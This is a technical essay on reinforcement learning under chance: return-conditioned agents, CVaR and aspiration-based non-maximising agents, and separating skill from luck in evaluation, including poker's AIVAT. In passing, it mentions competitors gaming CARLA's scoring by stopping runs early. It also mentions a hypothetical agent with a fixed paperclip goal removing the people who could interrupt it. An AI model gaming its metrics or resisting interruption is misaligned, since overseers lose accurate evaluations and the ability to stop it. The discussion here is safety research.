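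SPLT's driving score is hard to reconcile with the official rules. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, the score for a route is the percentage covered multiplied by a penalty factor. This factor starts at 1 and is multiplied by a number below 1 for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. The average score therefore can't exceed the average percentage covered, but SPLT has a score of 57.8 with 37% covered. Either Li and colleagues used a different formula or one of the figures is wrong. Under the official rule, SPLT would have scored below plain imitation.

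SPLT's infraction score also makes it look safer than it was, because a car that hardly moves has fewer chances to break a rule. If violations build up evenly with distance, SPLT's penalty factor for a complete route would be about 0.44, compared with 0.51 for Decision Transformer and 0.66 for UNREST. By this rough estimate, SPLT drove less safely per kilometre than either of them.

Participants in CARLA's public competition have exploited the same weakness by ending their runs early on purpose. A car that stopped after 60% of a route without a violation scored 60, while one that finished the route but hit two vehicles scored 36. CARLA changed the penalty formula in March 2025 after participants learned to do this.

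UNREST can also become too cautious. In one variant, Li and colleagues replaced the search for similar states with simple rules, such as treating every approach to a traffic light as uncertain. The infraction score in the familiar town rose from 70.2 to 72.6, but the share of the route covered fell from 84% to 44%.

A planner can average over possible outcomes rather than assume the best or the worst. *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (Luo, Pettet and colleagues, 2025) presents L-MAP, which plans in blocks of three actions, samples several possible results for each block and averages the predicted returns. The network that sorts blocks into types doesn't receive the return, so a lucky and an unlucky use of the same block count as the same behaviour.

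On walking and hopping robots with added randomness, L-MAP averaged 68.6, conservative Q-learning 61.5 and Trajectory Transformer 46.3. A planner designed to avoid risk averaged 48.7, though it beat L-MAP on some datasets. On the standard deterministic versions, which also included a third robot, L-MAP and Trajectory Transformer scored almost the same (79.7 and 78.9). This supports the explanation that Trajectory Transformer's search favours plans that rely on luck, although the two planners also differ in other ways.

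In traffic, a small chance of a serious crash may barely change the average outcome, so some recent driving planners prepare for several futures without treating the worst one as certain. *CoPlanner* (2025) makes plans that share one short opening segment across all plausible futures, then branch into a separate continuation for each. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) also allows for vehicles that are hidden from view, and picks out one hoped-for future from those it samples. With such a plan, a car can approach a blind junction slowly enough to stop, instead of waiting until the road is known to be clear.

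*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* uses a full worst-case assumption. This makes more sense against a real opponent than in traffic, where few drivers try to respond in the most harmful way.

*An Uncertainty-Weighted Decision Transformer for Navigation in Dense, Complex Driving Scenarios* (2025) describes an agent that chooses safer manoeuvres when its predictions are uncertain. On a simulated roundabout, it had the lowest collision rate of the methods tested and also travelled further. The agent measures uncertainty that comes from gaps in what the model has learned. More data could fill those gaps, but no amount of data would reveal what a particular driver is about to do.

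### When a short target is enough

Much of UNREST's advantage may come simply from shorter targets. When Li and colleagues cut the episodes every 100 steps, regardless of where the unpredictable events occurred, the agent scored 59.2 in the familiar town and 58.5 in the new one. This closed about half of the gap between Decision Transformer and UNREST in the familiar town, and about 70% of it in the new one. They also varied the horizon the agent uses while driving from 50 to 1,000 steps, and 100 worked best.

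A short target leaves out the value of the state at the end of the stretch, which an n-step advantage label includes. This does no harm if that value is about the same for every action being considered. Li and colleagues argue that this is nearly true of driving, because a trip consists of largely separate tasks, such as making a turn or passing a traffic light. In their data, the stretches with the best returns over 100, 500 and 1,000 steps led to similar results.

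The assumption fails when an action causes harm after the target ends. In their reward, good driving earns up to about 1 point per step, while a collision deducts 10 points and ends the trip. Suppose a risky manoeuvre gains 5 points in the next ten seconds but carries a 2% chance of a crash soon afterwards, with five minutes of driving left. The rest of the trip is worth up to 3,000 points, so the expected loss is up to about 60, but a ten-second target counts only the gain of 5.

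UNREST can also take the return of the whole trip as an extra input, but the agent seems to have relied on it very little. Removing it changed the driving score by only about a point, up in one town and down in the other. In deterministic tasks, cutting the return removes useful information without removing any luck. On nine standard robot datasets, UNREST averaged 73.0 and Decision Transformer 74.7, and Li and colleagues attribute UNREST's lower score to unnecessary cuts.

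Research on other offline methods is similarly divided. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested existing algorithms on datasets up to 1,000 times the usual size. Many of the algorithms stopped improving well below the best possible performance, and several ways of shortening the horizon helped substantially. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies three ways in which shortening the horizon can make the best policy impossible to find, but does not establish which tasks avoid these problems.

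A designer can keep the short stretch and add the missing value estimate at its end, but this also brings in any errors in the value function. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared predicted returns with the returns that followed. With 10-step plans, the predictions were about 2 points too high for every planner, whatever its search method. The paper attributes this to the value function, which was designed to favour the better outcomes in the log.

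Optimism of this kind matters less when the agent can correct it through experience. The planner in *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026), which keeps learning as it acts, is optimistic when it chooses actions and conservative when it computes its learning targets. An agent trained only on a fixed driving log cannot correct its optimism this way before it is on the road.

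A builder can look for delayed harm before training by grouping the logged stretches by manoeuvre and comparing the average return after each cut. If close following leads to much worse returns after the cut than keeping a distance does, a ten-second target is too short for that choice. A small log may contain too few crashes to show a difference, so finding no difference in one is weak evidence that the cut is safe.

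## Setting the target and the attitude to risk

A target for the expected return sets the average return but not how widely returns vary around it. A sure return of 10 and an even chance of 20 or nothing both average 10, so either satisfies a request for an expected return of 10. Someone who has to pay a bill of 10 would want the sure return, while someone who has to pay a bill of 20 would want the gamble. Training on expected returns removes luck from the labels, but it doesn't determine which of these options the agent should choose.

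### Four meanings of "10"

A user who enters a target of 10 may mean any of four things. Let G be the return of one episode and E[G] its average over many episodes.

- An average of 10: find a policy with E[G] = 10.
- The best chance of at least 10: maximise P(G ≥ 10).
- The highest average: maximise E[G], with 10 standing for "a lot".
- Good worst cases: maximise the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR.

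CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst share α of episodes. At α = 25% it is the average of the worst quarter, and at α = 100% it is the ordinary average. One can compute it as

CVaR(G) = the maximum over c of: c − E[max(c − G, 0)] / α.

Here c is a trial threshold, and max(c − G, 0) is how far the return G falls short of it. The best c is the return at the upper edge of the worst share α. For an option that returns 11 with probability 80% and 0 otherwise, the best c at α = 25% is 11, and the formula gives 11 − (0.2 × 11)/0.25 = 2.2.

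Suppose an agent makes one choice among five options.

| Option | Average | Chance of at least 10 | Average of the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 | 6 | 0% | 6 |
| 11 with probability 80%, otherwise 0 | 8.8 | 80% | 2.2 |
| 20 or 0, equally likely | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 25 or 5, equally likely | 15 | 50% | 5 |
| 100 with probability 1%, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1% | 0 |

The four requests lead to four different rows. The 20-or-0 bet averages 10, the 11-or-0 option has the best chance of reaching 10, the 25-or-5 bet has the highest average, and the sure 6 does best in its worst quarter of outcomes. An agent can also average 10 by mixing options. If it takes the 25-or-5 bet four times out of nine and the sure 6 otherwise, it never gets less than 5.

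Realised-return conditioning optimises none of these quantities, because it depends only on how often each option returned the exact number requested. Suppose the old controller chose all five options equally often. A request for 10 then matches nothing in the log. A request for 6 selects the sure 6, which is timid, since the 25-or-5 bet risks one point for an even chance of gaining 19. Lowering the request to 5 selects that bet and raises the average from 6 to 15. A request for 100, the highest in this log, selects the jackpot, which has the lowest average, 1. This is the opposite of the usual expectation, described in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, that the policy approaches the one with the highest average as the target rises without limit.

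A yes-or-no label for "at least 10" does better, but one round of training on it only moves the agent towards the best chance of success. In this example, the success rate rises from 36% to 63%, while the best option succeeds 80% of the time. Expected-return labels, shown in the table's second column, suit users who want a particular average return or the highest one. For the other two requests, a designer could use the third or fourth column as the label. This is easy with a single decision, but in a longer episode the values in those columns depend on the rewards the agent has already collected.

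### Chasing the target after bad luck

A return-conditioned agent's *return-to-go* is the target minus the rewards received so far. When chance affects the rewards, pursuing this remainder can make the agent gamble to recover a loss.

Suppose a game has two rounds and a target of 10. In each round, the safe choice pays 5 with probability 98% and otherwise 0, so it averages 4.9. The gamble pays 10 with probability 30% and otherwise 0, so it averages 3. If the agent plays safe in the first round and gets 0, the return-to-go is still 10. Only the gamble has ever paid 10 in one round, so the agent gambles, even though the safe choice has a higher average.

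The agent also chooses badly after good luck. If it gambles first and wins, its return-to-go is 0. The gamble gives a return of 0 far more often than the safe choice does, so the agent gambles 97% of the time in the second round and gives up almost 2 points on average. Over the whole game, if the old controller chose evenly between the two options, an agent asked for 10 averages about 8.6, while playing safe twice averages 9.8.

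Gambling after a loss is sometimes the right choice. If the user must pay a bill of 10 and anything less is worthless, the safe choice can't reach 10 after a first-round 0, while the gamble does 30% of the time. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) cites studies in which animals seem to behave similarly. Those that expected to find less food than they required tended to prefer variable food sources, while those above their requirement tended to prefer reliable ones. Preferring the variable source makes sense for an animal that will otherwise starve, but a return-conditioned agent behaves this way even when the user only wants a high average.

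Subtraction can also make the agent miss an average return that it could have achieved. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* gives an example with a target of 10. The first action gives a reward of 15 or 1, with equal probability. After the 15, the return-to-go is −5, which the agent cannot achieve, and the episode ends at 15. After the 1, the return-to-go is 9, the agent collects 9, and the episode ends at 10. The average is 12.5. To average 10, the agent would have to end the episode with a total of 5 after the unlucky start, but with subtraction it aims for 10 in every episode, regardless of what it would have received in the other branch.

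### Aiming at an average without maximising

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have designed agents whose goal is an expected return equal to a given number, which they call an *aspiration*. Their project, SatisfIA, responds to the worry that when a reward only roughly measures what people want, the policy that maximises it may be an extreme one that nobody wants. *Aspiration-based designs 1: informal introduction*, a post from spring 2024, names Decision Transformer as the closest existing design. A note in the next post, *Aspiration-based designs 2: formal framework, basic algorithm*, adds that Decision Transformer implicitly has the same kind of goal. Its users do hope it will achieve the expected return they specify, but training it on realised returns does not produce this when chance affects outcomes.

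The approach differs from *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting any option that is good enough. A satisficer asked for at least 10 may still maximise, because 50 also meets that target, but an aspiration-based agent asked for an average of 10 would miss its goal by averaging 50.

The basic algorithm plans with a model of the environment. Before the episode starts, it computes the highest and lowest expected return that any policy could get from each state, and after each action in that state. The agent then repeats five steps:

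1. For each action, take the value in that action's range that is closest to the current aspiration. This is the action's own aspiration.
2. Pick one action whose aspiration is at or below the current one, and another whose aspiration is at or above it.
3. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average of their aspirations equal to the current one.
4. Carry out the chosen action and observe the next state.
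5. Find how far up its range the action's aspiration was, and set the new aspiration equally far up the range of the new state.

The post's example is a household robot that shops for apples. It can walk to the market, take public transport that arrives in time two times in three, or stay at home. At the market it can buy 3 or 6 apples. It can therefore average 3 to 6 apples by walking, 2 to 4 by taking public transport and 0 by staying at home.

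Suppose the aspiration is 2.5 apples. If the robot's two candidate actions are walking and staying at home, their aspirations are 3 and 0. The robot walks with probability 5/6 and then buys 3 apples, so it buys 2.5 on average. If public transport is a candidate, its range of 2 to 4 already includes 2.5, so the robot chooses it with certainty. Because 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the robot's new aspiration when it reaches the market is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. This happens with probability 2/3. Otherwise the robot arrives too late and its aspiration is 0. The higher aspiration at the market makes up for the times the robot gets nothing, so the average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

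If the model is correct and the initial aspiration lies within the range for the starting state, the agent's expected return equals the aspiration exactly. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. Step 3 preserves the average by construction. Step 5 preserves it because each end of an action's range is the average, over the possible next states, of the reward plus the corresponding end of the next state's range. The same holds for any point a fixed fraction of the way from the lower end to the upper end.

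In the two-round game, the possible average totals run from 6 (gamble twice) to 9.8 (play safe twice). The planner can immediately rule out an average of 10, although most pairs of safe choices return exactly 10. Suppose the user asks for an average of 9 and the agent plays safe first. The possible average totals then run from 7.9 to 9.8, and 9 is 58% of the way up that range. The second-round range is 3 to 4.9 whatever the first round returned, so the new aspiration is always 4.1, and bad luck in the first round no longer leads to a bigger gamble in the second.

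### What the average leaves open

A guarantee about the average permits some terrible policies. *Aspiration-based designs 2* points out that an agent could toss a weighted coin at the start, then either maximise or minimise for the whole episode. If the aspiration were a pre-industrial global temperature, such an agent might randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Step 1 is meant to reduce this spread. Suppose the agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and wants one in total. Keeping each action's aspiration as close as possible to the current one yields exactly one apple. If the agent instead rescales the aspiration to each action's range, it tosses a coin on both days and ends up with 0, 1 or 2.

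*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The user specifies a region of acceptable averages, such as ten pieces of fruit in total at no more than one euro each. The agent mixes a freely chosen action with others that pull the averages back into the region. The guarantee still holds in finite environments that never return to an earlier state.

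This extension lets a user express some attitudes to risk. If a quantity is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, its average is the probability of the event. A user can therefore ask for at least an 80% chance of one outcome and at most a 1% chance of another, if some policy achieves both. Dima and colleagues also give a recursive formula for the variance of the return, which the agent can use to prefer steadier actions. For both the variance and their safety criteria, they advise making actions with low scores more likely while keeping some randomness, rather than strictly minimising the score, because a designed criterion may be as flawed as a reward.

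Learning the ranges from experience has proved harder than computing them from a model. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* describes a two-month attempt to learn three value functions together, one for the agent's own policy and one for each end of the range. Contrary to the theory, simply subtracting received rewards came closer to the requested averages than rescaling did. According to the post, this is because rescaling requires accurate values, whereas an ordinary maximiser only has to rank actions correctly. An agent that subtracts can also correct an early overshoot if it can stop collecting rewards.

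A later version learned the two ends of the range separately. With a million training steps instead of 100,000, rescaling caught up with subtraction in a boat-racing game and a repeated bandit, but the method still did poorly in an empty grid. Heitzig then moved the project from learning to planning. So the guarantee is more of a design principle than a working tool for someone who has logged data but no model of the environment.

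### Objections to aspiration-based agents

One reader of the Q-learning post worried that a very powerful agent would go to unreasonable lengths to make the requested number of apples as likely as possible. The reply was that the algorithm looks for a policy with the right average, regardless of how often the exact number comes up, and doesn't maximise any probability. This answers the objection, because extra effort gains nothing once the average is right. But a harmful policy can also have the right average, so the risk of harm depends heavily on how the agent picks its two candidate actions.

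Heitzig and colleagues found that simple rules meant to keep an agent's behaviour moderate can backfire. In one example, the agent has a week to gather 14 apples and can pick at most 6 a day. When they penalised aspirations near the ends of the range, the agent picked 6 apples on each of the first two days, 2 on the third and none after that. When they penalised large daily harvests instead, it picked none for four days, then 2, 6 and 6. Both rules cover only the next step, so the team turned to criteria that take later steps into account.

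Other critics argue that maximisation is the wrong thing to worry about. An agent asked for a fixed, very large number of paperclips might still remove the people who could interrupt it, because its goal conflicts with theirs. Heitzig and colleagues agree that conflicting goals are a separate problem and present aspirations as only one possible ingredient of safety.

A more philosophical objection is that any behaviour maximises some function, so a non-maximising agent is impossible. *Aspiration-based designs 1* accepts that such a function can always be constructed afterwards, but reserves the word "maximiser" for an agent that receives a function and searches for its highest value. The distinction matters in practice because extreme actions come from the search.

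### Stating the attitude to risk directly

*Distributional* reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns rather than only the average, so a designer can optimise any column in the table of five options. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), early methods had one fixed attitude to risk. Later methods took it as an input, and a 2021 method learned to do so by drawing risk settings at random during training. The user of such an agent sets its level of caution rather than a target return.

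An agent that maximises its average total reward can ignore past rewards, because they add the same constant to every option. Under the other goals, past rewards can change which action is best. In the two-round game, an agent maximising its chance of a total of at least 10 should play safe in the second round after a 5 and gamble after a 0. A policy that sees only the round number can't do both. It could remember the full history, but the number of possible histories grows very quickly with the length of the episode.

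Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, show that tracking one extra number is enough for many goals of this kind. They call this number the *stock*. Bäuerle and Ott used the same idea in 2011 to optimise CVaR. The stock starts at a chosen value c₀, and each reward is added to it as it is received. If rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, the update is c′ = (c + r)/γ. The agent optimises the distribution of x = c₀ + G, the starting stock plus the return.

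| Request | Starting stock | Maximise the average of |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | any value | x |
| Best chance of at least 10 | −10 | 1 if x ≥ 0, otherwise 0 |
| Every return as close to 10 as possible | −10 | −x² |
| Good worst cases | −c | min(x, 0) |

In the last row, c is the threshold from the CVaR formula. For any fixed c, maximising that formula is the same as maximising the average of min(G − c, 0). A designer can solve the task for a range of starting stocks and keep the one that gives the highest CVaR.

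A request for an average of exactly 10 doesn't fit this table, because scoring single returns can't express it. A score that is highest at 10 and lower at 8 and 12 rates an even chance of 8 or 12 below a sure 10, although both options average 10. Such requests need something like the mixing that aspiration-based agents use.

If the stock starts at −10 and there is no discounting, it is the negative of the return-to-go. Return-conditioned agents therefore already receive the number that a risk-sensitive policy needs. They use it to look up which actions preceded that exact return in the log, whereas a stock-augmented agent uses it to choose the best action for the stated goal.

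Ávila Pires and colleagues built a deep-learning agent on this principle and tested it in small grid worlds and the Atari game Pong. A single trained agent could reach various specific scores in Pong, with the starting stock setting the target. Atari games usually involve little chance, so the Pong result is stronger evidence of control over the score than of control over risk. The approach also requires learning a distribution of returns for every combination of state and stock, which is harder than learning a value function.

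### How designers set targets now

On three collections of benchmarks, *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) followed the common practice of setting the target return to the highest return in the log. In its grid worlds, drawing the target at random from around a set value worked better than using a fixed target. The paper suggests that a fixed target biases the agent towards particular goal locations. If so, the agent was treating the target as evidence about where the goal was, which is the same error as in the example of the lucky bridge crossings.

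Other designers automate the choice of target. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) describes an earlier method that predicts the distribution of returns and then samples a target from it, giving extra weight to high returns because experts are more likely to achieve them. It criticises the method for applying one assumption about experts to games with very different rewards. Another problem is that, when chance affects returns, the extra weight favours lucky returns as much as skilful ones.

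*Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes predicting the target with a network as more practical than setting it by hand, and cites two examples. Autotuned Decision Transformer uses learned values, which average over luck to some extent. Reinformer predicts a high expectile of the return-to-go, which does not distinguish luck from skill.

*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) describes a system that decides when to send notifications. At each step, a network predicts several quantiles of the return-to-go from the history so far, instead of subtracting the rewards received from an initial target. The operator chooses a quantile rather than a specific return, so the target stays within the range of returns that usually follow such a history in the log.

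This prevents chasing, but it doesn't make a high request safe. In the second round of the two-round game, the logged returns are 0 in 36% of cases, 5 in 49% and 10 in 15%. Any quantile between 36% and 85% gives a target of 5, so the agent makes the safe choice even after an unlucky first round. A quantile of 90% gives a target of 10, so the agent gambles regardless of how the first round went.

### Choosing a target the data support

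*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a low target may lead the agent to imitate mediocre episodes, while a high one may fall outside the data. When outcomes are partly random, even a target well inside the data can be too high if most of the episodes that reached it were lucky. A builder can guard against all three problems as follows.

1. Establish what the user means. Ask what happens if the return is slightly below the target, and what happens if it is far below. If a near miss is worthless, the request is about the chance of reaching a threshold. If a disaster is unacceptable, choose a level α and use CVaR.
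2. Label the log with the matching quantity. Group averages or a value function serve for requests about averages. Thresholds and CVaR call for an estimate of the distribution and a policy that sees the rewards so far.
3. Find the range of averages that is possible from each kind of starting state, and tell the user when a request falls outside it. For the two-round game, the answer to a request for an average of 10 is that 9.8 is the most any policy can get.
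4. Lower each estimate to allow for limited data. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 10. An average of 12 from 400 episodes has a standard error of 0.5, while an average of 15 from 4 episodes has a standard error of 5. Two standard errors below the estimates are 11 and 5, so 12 is the better-supported target.
5. Run the agent at several targets up to that level, in a simulator or a limited trial. If the average return stops rising or starts to fall as the target increases, go back to the last target before that point.
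6. Decide how the target changes during an episode. For a threshold, subtract the rewards received and let the policy see what remains. For an average, estimate afresh at each state what is still possible, so that one piece of bad luck doesn't turn into a larger request.

The fourth step matters most for rare behaviour, because the highest of many estimated averages often belongs to a small, lucky group. Re-estimating that group's average on episodes not used to choose it removes this bias, if the log is large enough to set some aside.

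## Judging the agent by skill rather than luck

The basic test of an agent's performance is to run it many times at each of several target returns and plot its average return against the target. If the agent achieves the averages that users request, the points lie on the diagonal.

In the gambling game with two losing bets and a guaranteed return of 1, the average return of the agent conditioned on realised returns rises to −0.17 at a target of 1, then drops to −5 at a target of 5, far below the diagonal where average return equals target. Paster and colleagues judge methods by the highest average they reach and by how closely the averages follow the targets. A horizontal line at the old controller's average, here −2.17, is also useful because it shows that the agent does worse than the old controller when the target is any of three of the four returns in the log.

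A single plot can hide errors that cancel out. If a robot gets 3 points too many from easy starting states and 3 too few from hard ones, its average may still lie on the diagonal. Plotting each kind of start separately would reveal both errors.

### How many runs are enough

The standard error of an average return is the standard deviation σ of individual returns divided by the square root of the number of runs. The true average usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so estimating it to within ±d takes about (2σ/d)² runs.

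| Behaviour | Standard deviation of one return | Runs for ±1 | Runs for ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling agent asked for 1 | 2.6 | 27 | 2,700 |
| Delivery robot on the bridge | 5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 9.9 | 400 | 40,000 |

Comparing two agents whose returns vary equally takes twice as many runs of each to get the same margin of error, because both averages are uncertain. The formula also fails when rare events matter. A hundred runs of the 1% gamble have a 37% chance of containing no wins. Every return is then 0, so the measured standard deviation is also 0 and the result looks exact.

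One good episode is very little evidence of skill. When asked for a return of 1, the gambling agent gets it in five episodes out of six, but its average return is −0.17. It has a 16% chance of getting a return of 1 ten times in a row.

Tests of language-model agents have the same problem. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 attempts at benchmark tasks and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run. Many published improvements are no larger than that. Some variation remained even with the model's random sampling turned off. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared agent configurations on research tasks. Differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and the other 53.9% came from repeating the same configuration. At that ratio, averaging five runs of each configuration would raise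 the first share to about 81%. Weaker configurations need more runs because their scores varied more.

With a simulator, a builder can give two agents the same chance events, so that luck cancels in the comparison. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) defines the *luck share* λ as the fraction of the variance in returns that the schedule of chance events explains. Comparing attempts under different schedules takes 1/(1 − λ) times as many repetitions as comparing attempts under the same one, or four times as many if λ is 0.75. But sharing a schedule makes it harder to measure the average return. With the same λ, eight attempts under one schedule provide only as much information about that average as 1.3 independent attempts.

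### Splitting a return into skill and luck

People find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge a decision. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate medical decisions and monetary gambles, and told them everything the decision-maker had known. Participants rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, even though those who were asked said outcomes shouldn't count. Baron and Hershey called this *outcome bias*, and realised-return labels have a similar flaw.

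A value function makes it possible to separate the decision from its result. After each step, the agent has received a reward r and moved from state s to state s′. The change in its prospects splits into two parts:

r + V(s′) − V(s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + [r + V(s′) − Q(s, a)]

The first bracket is the advantage of the action. The second is the difference between what followed the action and what follows it on average. Adding up the left-hand side over an episode cancels the value of every state in between, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is the return minus V(start), so

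return − V(start) = sum of advantages (skill) + sum of (r + V(s′) − Q) (luck).

Q(s, a) is by definition the average of r + V(s′), so the luck term averages zero for every action in every state.

In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) derive this split by treating the environment as a second player, "nature", whose moves are the chance events. Luck is then nature's advantage. Their version covers only luck in the next state, but the formula above also covers luck in the reward.

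In the gambling game, V(start) is the old controller's average of −2.17.

| Episode | Return | V(start) | Skill | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bet, won | 5 | −2.17 | −2.83 | +10 |
| Large bet, lost | −15 | −2.17 | −2.83 | −10 |
| Small bet, won | 1 | −2.17 | −0.33 | +3.5 |
| Small bet, lost | −6 | −2.17 | −0.33 | −3.5 |
| Safe action | 1 | −2.17 | +3.17 | 0 |

The winning small bet and the safe action both return 1, but the bet was slightly worse than the controller's average choice and the safe action was much better.

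The split also works over several steps. In the earlier two-round game, the safe choice pays 5 with probability 98% and the gamble pays 10 with probability 30%. If the old controller chose each option half the time, V(start) is 7.9, and in each round the safe choice has an advantage of +0.95 and the gamble −0.95. One agent plays safe, gets nothing, then gambles and wins. Another plays safe twice and gets 5 each time. Both finish with 10, but the first has a total skill of 0 and luck of +2.1, while the second has a skill of +1.9 and luck of +0.2.

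Skill here is always relative to the policy that defines V and Q. The small bet has a skill of −3.5 instead of −0.33 when measured against the best policy, which always takes the safe action. An agent's skill averages zero when measured against its own policy, however good the agent is, because advantages average to zero under the policy that defines them. Comparing agents therefore requires one reference policy for all of them. An agent's average skill is then the amount by which its expected return exceeds that of the reference policy.

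### Learning the split from data

In practice, nobody knows V and Q exactly. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, train a network to estimate V and the advantages together, by minimising

(return − sum of estimated advantages − estimated V(start))².

The network must keep the average advantage in each state at zero under the policy being evaluated. Otherwise it could set every advantage equal to the reward at that step and bring the loss to zero without learning anything useful. The method outperformed a standard advantage estimator in most of the environments tested, but it needs data from the policy it evaluates.

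Leaving out luck gives wrong values when the data come from another policy. In an example from *Skill or Luck?*, half of all episodes end at once with a return of 0. In the rest, the agent chooses between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0. A policy that always chooses the rewarded action has a value of 0.5. If the old controller, which collected the data, chose that action only 10% of the time, the original method estimates the value at 0.09. The formula accounts for the episodes in which the controller chose the unrewarded action through that action's advantage, but it has no term for the early endings, which outnumber the successes ten to one and lower the estimate.

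Pan and Schölkopf therefore also subtract an estimated luck term, and require it to average zero over the possible next states. This takes a model of the environment, and theirs sorts transitions into 16 types and predicts how likely each type is after a given action. The luck term is the estimate for the type that occurred minus the average over all types.

The experiments tested the idea on five simplified Atari games, using sequences of 8, 16 or 32 steps and 20 training runs each. These are the scores for 32 steps.

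| Game | Random transitions | No correction | Skill term only | Skill and luck terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | Yes | 2 | 215 | 269 |
| Freeway | Yes | 8 | 58.8 | 62.9 |
| Seaquest | Yes | 4 | 822 | 1,225 |
| Breakout | No | 3,179 | 8,120 | 7,372 |
| Space Invaders | No | 308 | 12,560 | 14,970 |

The luck term helped in all three games with random transitions. In Breakout the difference was within the variation between training runs. Space Invaders is deterministic, but the luck term still helped, probably because the agent can't see everything that determines what happens next. The main drawback was that training took about 15 hours instead of 2, mostly because of the environment model.

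Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed most of that overhead by predicting a compressed summary of the next observation instead of the whole image. On 47 full Atari games, the agent performed about as well as Rainbow, a well-known value-based agent, with a tenth of the data. Removing the luck term lowered its overall score from 2.79 to 1.75. The games included some luck because they used sticky actions. Better game scores are indirect evidence because they don't show that the network correctly estimated the luck in any particular step.

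The same experiments show that luck depends on what the agent remembers. In BattleZone, a tank game with a limited view, an agent with a memory of the whole episode could predict the next observation with much less uncertainty than one that saw only the last four frames. The agent with the longer memory can foresee some events that count as luck for the other.

### Subtracting the cards in poker

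Poker researchers need to separate skill from luck because games against professionals are expensive. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). That is a huge margin by professional standards, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

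An earlier technique called MIVAT adjusts each result for the cards that the players received. It uses a fixed guess u at how good each chance outcome is, and adds

(average of u over all possible outcomes) − (u of the outcome that occurred).

If the probabilities are correct, this correction averages to zero whatever the guesses are. The gambling game's small bet, which returns 1 or −6, shows the effect.

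| Guesses for a win and a loss | Corrected score after a win | Corrected score after a loss | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | −6 | −2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 and −6 (exact) | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 0 and −2 (rough) | 0 | −5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| −2 and 0 (backwards) | 2 | −7 | −2.5 | 4.5 |

Good guesses remove the luck and bad ones add noise, but neither changes the average, so an agent can't improve its expected score by adapting its play to the correction.

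*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) applies the same correction to the agent's own random choices when the evaluator knows the agent's strategy. For the gambling agent asked for 1, correcting for chance with exact values gives a score of −2.5 after a small bet and 1 after the safe action. Correcting for the agent's choice as well gives −0.17 in every episode, which is its true average. This correction removes differences in advantage between the agent's actions because it is meant to measure the whole policy rather than single decisions.

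Second, AIVAT averages over private cards that the agent might have held. The opponent can't see those cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were. One observed hand therefore gives information about many possible hands, and AIVAT weights each by how likely the agent was to hold it and play as it did.

Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The standard deviation per hand was 26.0 chips when counting chips, 21.3 with MIVAT and 8.1 with AIVAT. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs about a tenth as many hands as counting chips. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AIVAT worked even better for the poker program DeepStack, which had better value estimates.

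The correction can turn an apparent loss into an estimated gain. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) compares two results for the 10,000 hands that the program Pluribus played against professionals. The raw result was a loss of 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. The AIVAT estimate was a gain of 48, with a standard error of 25.

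Outside card games, the hard part is knowing the probabilities. Suppose an evaluator wrongly believes that the small bet wins 60% of the time but has every other value exactly right. Every small bet then gets a corrected score of −1.8 instead of −2.5. The score is wrong by 0.7, even though it looks precise because it never varies. A simulator's designer can look up the probabilities of its chance events, but on a real road the evaluator has to estimate them, and the guarantee then depends on those estimates.

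### When the value function is poor

In poker, a poor value function means that more hands are needed to measure a player's skill. Burch and colleagues based their value estimates on a strong strategy playing against itself in Leduc hold'em, a very small version of poker. When they evaluated that strategy against itself, AIVAT removed more than 99% of the standard deviation. When one player instead called or raised at random, it removed only 48% to 75%. Correcting for both players' choices left a higher standard deviation than correcting for the strong player's alone (1.78 chips against 1.44), because the estimates didn't fit the random player.

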